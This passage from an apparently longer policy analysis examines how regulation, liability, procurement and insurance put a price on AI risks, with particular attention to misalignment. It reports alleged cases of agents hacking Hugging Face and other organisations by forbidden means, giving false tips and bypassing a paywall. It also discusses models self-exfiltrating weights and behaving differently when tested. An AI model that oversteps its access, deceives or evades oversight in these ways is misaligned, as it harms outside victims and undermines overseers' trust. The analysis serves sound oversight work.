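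The lesson about who pays the auditor applies better to AI. Illinois will require annual audits, but the developer will hire the auditor, much as Gujarat's plants did. The state could instead collect a fee from each developer and pay the auditors itself. It would also have to guarantee the auditors access by law, or a developer could still punish a critical auditor by slowing the work.

### Which remedies would help

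Repeating a sample of tests is probably the easiest part of the experiment to copy. Suppose a developer misreports five of its 20 benchmark results. If officials repeat two of the 20 at random, and a repeat always exposes a misreported result, they have a 45% chance of catching at least one. Repeating a benchmark is also far cheaper than running a new uplift study. The AI Office already has the power to test models itself, but with 36 people in the unit, it would have to choose carefully which tests to run.

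Repeating a company's test catches false results, but it doesn't reveal that an honestly reported test was too weak. OpenAI's 59% scores would have passed this check, since officials using the same format would presumably have got about the same numbers. They would have needed a harder test of their own to find the difference between o3 and o1. Regulators therefore need people who can design tests as well as run them, and those people are scarce and expensive.

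A reporting standard such as STREAM is cheaper. Companies could meet most of its criteria by copying each other's reporting practices, and a few details would often be enough to expose a weak test. Because OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format for o3, outsiders could later explain the tied scores. But a reporting standard cannot ensure that a test is good, so a company could get full marks for carefully describing an easy one.

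Audits can go further because auditors see confidential material. At the highest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do that. Audits today are therefore better at catching carelessness than fraud. The researchers want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse once its assumptions no longer hold, such as after a major model update.

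Many of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain business from the proposal. Because of that work, they also know the practical obstacles better than most people. They acknowledge that auditing, too, could become box-ticking, especially if the number of auditors grows faster than their skill.

### The case for paperwork

Defenders of disclosure laws do not expect documents alone to make a model safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. How well this works will depend partly on choices California is still making, such as how detailed a framework must be.

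Records also remain after employees forget or leave. The European code requires signatories to keep test records, so if a model causes harm in 2030, investigators could use them to find out what its developer knew in 2026. An executive who has to sign a statement that a study took place will probably ask to see the study.

Many companies have not clearly given anyone this responsibility. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, the median company scored 0% on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. SB 53 requires a framework to cover governance, which gives a company a reason to name someone who will be accountable for a missing test.

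Written promises can also support a lawsuit. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's releases with its commitments only because the company had published both. Bonta's complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's assurances that it tested dangerous models in secure, constantly monitored environments. He alleges that hundreds of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, after it missed or ignored weeks of signs that agents were escaping. Without those assurances, he could still have called the testing dangerous but would have had much less basis for accusing OpenAI of misleading the public.

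The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that this will happen often. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Events so far fit that warning. Bonta sued after an intrusion that the victim had detected, and he used older laws because SB 53 did not cover the intrusion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers it a mistake that California settled for the narrower version. The Midas Project's allegations concern missing safeguards and assessments, with no injured company to complain about them, and they have not led to a public case.

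## Which risks carry a price, and how misalignment compares

Developers face the clearest financial consequences for neglecting CBRN misuse, cyber misuse and the theft of model weights, mostly through regulation. They also face financial consequences for neglecting misalignment, but these are less certain and cover a smaller share of the harm as the harm grows.

### Six risks compared

A risk has a meaningful price when a duty or contract names it, outsiders check on it, and neglecting it brings a consequence that is large compared with the cost of testing.

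| Risk | Named in a duty? | Do outsiders check? | Consequence of neglect | Large beside the cost of testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Yes, in the EU code and SB 53 | Partly, through the code's outside evaluators and voluntary federal tests | Fines; damages if victims can prove the model's role | In the EU, if a fine is likely enough |
| Cyber misuse | Yes in the code; SB 53 leaves out attacks that people supervise | Yes, often government testers | Fines; the US government can also halt sales, as it did with Fable 5 | Yes, since 19 days of lost sales can exceed an EU fine |
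| Harmful manipulation | Only in the code | Partly, but good tests are scarce | EU fine | In the EU, in theory |
| Theft of model weights | Yes, in the code and SB 53 | Partly, through the code's independent security reviewers | Fines, and the loss of the company's main asset | Yes, for a closed model |
| Loss of control after release | Yes, in the code and SB 53 | Partly, with less mature tests | Fines; damages to identifiable victims | Possibly for small harms, but not for a catastrophe |
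| Misalignment during training or internal use | Partly, because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies before release | Rarely, because outsiders usually arrive shortly before release | Lawsuits; an EU fine if the Act applies | Unknown until a court or the Commission decides |

The EU's maximum fine is the same for every risk, but officials could show a developer's neglect more easily for some risks than for others.

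The next table grades the four channels. A channel is strong if neglecting a risk could cost a developer more than testing for it would, and someone could realistically prove the neglect. It is weak if either condition is doubtful, and absent if it gives the developer almost no reason to address the risk. The grades reflect what the rules allow, since the Commission has not yet fined any developer.

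| Risk | Regulation | Liability | Procurement | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Strong | Weak | Absent | Weak |
| Cyber misuse | Strong | Weak | Absent | Weak |
| Harmful manipulation | Weak | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| Theft of model weights | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Loss of control after release | Weak | Weak | Absent | Weak |
| Misalignment during training or internal use | Weak | Weak | Absent | Absent |

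Regulation's strong grades apply mainly in the European Union, because a $1 million state penalty would not deter a large developer. An official who thought a company had tested poorly for manipulation or loss of control would struggle to name an accepted test that the company should have run.

Liability is weak for all of these risks, but for different reasons. After a biological or cyber attack, the developer can blame the attacker. People harmed by a stolen model would have to show that better security would have prevented the theft. Mass manipulation may harm a whole electorate without causing any one voter a loss they could sue over. When a model causes harm on its own, the victim has a better case, but the developer can pay damages only up to the value of its assets.

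Federal purchasing rules affect theft a little, because the Pentagon must develop security standards for AI suppliers. They also require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, which is somewhat relevant to manipulation. However, someone could still use a truthful model to mislead people by choosing which facts to present.

The insurer AIUC asks clients to document guardrails against CBRN and cyber misuse. Cyber insurers demand basic security measures, which also help protect model weights. Several AI policies cover losses caused by a client's rogue agent. No insurer has publicly tied a developer's premium to how its models behave during training.

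### Where misalignment already has a price

European rules explicitly list misalignment as a possible cause of loss of control. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also requires signatories to consider a model's tendencies when they look for risks. These tendencies include lawlessness, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. A developer therefore cannot meet the code just by showing that its model refuses to help criminals.

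California's law is similar in some respects. In the opening findings of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers expressed concern about catastrophic risks, including loss of control, from "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

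The lawsuits of November 2026 concern behavior that developers did not intend. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's complaint describes models taking "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks. OpenAI called the problem "misaligned model activity". The company said it had since notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a process for disclosing misalignment, taking on those costs before any court had ruled against it.

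More victims have come forward since July. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits cites news reports that OpenAI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. It also cites reports that Anthropic models gave Philadelphia police a false tip and bypassed a paywall to reach vote count data in Georgia. These harms seem to have been modest, but each case has an identifiable victim and a known developer, which a court needs. Misalignment therefore carries some price.

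### Where the price disappears

If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, the European code would require a report within five days, but California's law might not require one because it defines an incident narrowly.

California's lawmakers weakened their bill to address opponents' concerns, limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements. The last change matters especially for misalignment, because outsiders cannot criticise a poor assessment if they cannot see it.

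The EU does somewhat better on near misses, which the code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company that reports a serious incident must include any related pattern of near misses. The company may also have to update its model report after a near miss, as the Future of Life Institute explains. But this mostly means more paperwork, and the company may never need to file a separate incident report if nobody is harmed.

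Courts have not settled who pays when an AI agent acts on its own, and Anthropic has warned about this uncertainty, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Even a clear rule would not cover the worst cases, because no developer could pay for the damage and there might be no survivors to sue.

### What Bench-2-CoP found

Officials also need tests they can hold developers to. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether popular benchmarks could provide evidence of compliance with the EU code. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which appear in large developers' published reports. An AI model then labelled which of the code's capabilities and tendencies each question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

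The researchers then grouped the labels under the code's four named risks. The last column below separates questions about each risk's central capabilities from more loosely related ones.

| Risk | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the central capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN knowledge |
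| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading because most of those questions measure factual errors or social bias, and the researchers counted a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a sign that a model makes things up. The figure for loss of control is also too high. Of its 844 questions, 813 fall under misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories, which doesn't prevent a model from breaking into someone's server.

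The study shows that a developer could report excellent scores on well-known benchmarks without having tested for loss of control. But the same benchmarks contain only 17 questions on CBRN, so the study does not show that loss of control gets much less attention than weapons. Developers test for CBRN mainly with specialised tools. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio's tests, but did not include those tests among the six benchmarks they analysed.

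The study has other limits. The AI judge missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the human experts had assigned. The code does not specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which risk, so the study used its own mapping. It covered 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies, whereas the final code lists 14 and 10. It also left out confidential evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The study argues that evidence the public cannot see does little for accountability. That is a fair criticism of the system, but it is little help in judging how well developers test.

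Some specialized public tests already existed in 2025. METR had released RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research, and AISI had released RepliBench, which tests skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. That October, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model puts another through invented situations and a third grades the tested model for behavior such as deception. Developers therefore have tests to run in the areas where Prandi and colleagues found no questions. Officials still lack an agreed result that would show a model is unsafe.

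### Why misuse was easier to price

The code defines both CBRN and cyber risk partly by how much a model lowers the barriers for "malicious actors". Testers can therefore picture an attacker using a weapon that experts already understand, and an uplift study can measure how much the model helps. A law can then refer to that amount of help, as SB 53 does with "expert-level assistance". Governments have also worked for decades to stop biological and chemical weapons, so they already employed people who could judge the test results.

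Testers looking for misalignment have no attacker whose skills they can copy and no obvious comparison group. A misaligned model may also misbehave only in circumstances that nobody thought to create.

Rare behavior is also hard to catch. Suppose a model takes a harmful unauthorized action once in 10,000 tasks. A test with 1,000 independent tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, the action would happen about 100 times a day. The problem is less severe in misuse testing, because a tester who wants to know whether a model will help with a virus can ask it to. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will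 behave in use.

Regulators can more easily make developers pay for misuse risks in advance. After harm has occurred, however, courts may find it easier to make a developer pay for misalignment, because the developer has no outside attacker to blame, provided that the harm is small enough for the developer to pay.

### What customers already pay for

One reply is that misalignment costs developers money even when no law penalizes it. Customers want models that follow instructions. A coding agent that deletes a client's database will lose sales, so its developer has a reason to fix the problem before release. This argument works well for failures that happen often, that customers notice and that hurt those customers. It also explains why developers spend heavily on making models obedient, which they would do even without SB 53.

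The argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. Suppose an agent has one fault that costs its customer $1,000 once in every 100,000 tasks, and another that does $1 million of damage to an outsider once in every 10 million tasks. The average cost per task is one cent to the customer and ten cents to outsiders. A customer who considers only its own losses would pay up to one cent more per task for an agent with neither fault, although society would gain eleven cents. The customer might pay more if the outsider could sue it, which again depends on the law.

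A customer who sees only the finished work might be pleased with an agent that broke rules to produce it. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were using forbidden means to pursue the task they had been given. If customers cannot detect deception, they also cannot reward a developer for avoiding it.

A model has no customers during training. Companies that later buy it may hear about an escape, but OpenAI's strong third quarter suggests that many will keep buying if the product is good.

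### What could put a price on the rest

Duties that begin during training would cover the period customers do not see. The EU code already requires lighter tests at set points in development, but the Commission may be unable to enforce them if the Act's research exemption applies. Lawmakers could settle the dispute by stating that the exemption ends once a model's training passes the computing threshold.

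California could make a similar change by requiring a confidential report before a model's first extensive internal use, instead of waiting for the transparency report at release. At the earlier estimate of $250,000 to run a set of benchmarks, testing five extra snapshots of each of eight models would cost $10 million a year. A large developer could easily afford that, but it would be harder to deal with how quickly early snapshots change and how many more reports officials would have to read. A duty tied to major changes in ability or access would therefore probably work better than one tied to fixed dates.

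Charging developers for near misses would make poor containment expensive before anyone is badly hurt. Courts could do this through punitive damages, or a regulator could set a fixed fee. The main danger is that developers would hide their near misses. A developer that considers only money will report one if the fee is smaller than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a $100,000 fee and a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty for hiding would have to exceed $1 million, the maximum under SB 53 for any violation.

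If OpenAI did lose control of its agents more than 80 times, as California alleges it admitted, such a fee would have cost it at least $8 million. That is not much for a company of its size, but a higher fee would also require a higher penalty for concealment. Officials could instead waive the fee for prompt reports and punish only concealment. Similarly, American pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. With such a waiver, officials would learn more about near misses, but companies would have less financial reason to prevent them.

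The code's definition of a near miss would be too vague for either system, because people can dispute what could have happened. A fee should depend on an event that investigators can verify from records, such as a model accessing a computer without permission.

Strict liability would especially help victims of misalignment, because they would not have to show how a careful company would have prevented behavior that even experts may not understand. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last effect is plausible because a developer that must pay for any harm its model causes might prefer to run the finished service itself.

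None of these charges could match the full cost of a catastrophe larger than the developer's assets. To give developers a reason to prevent one, a government has to impose the cost beforehand, for example by delaying a model until the developer has shown that it can control the model. The suspension power in the proposed FRONTIER Act would partly do this. To use that power well against a misaligned model, officials would need evidence of the danger before the harm occurred, and current tests may not provide it.
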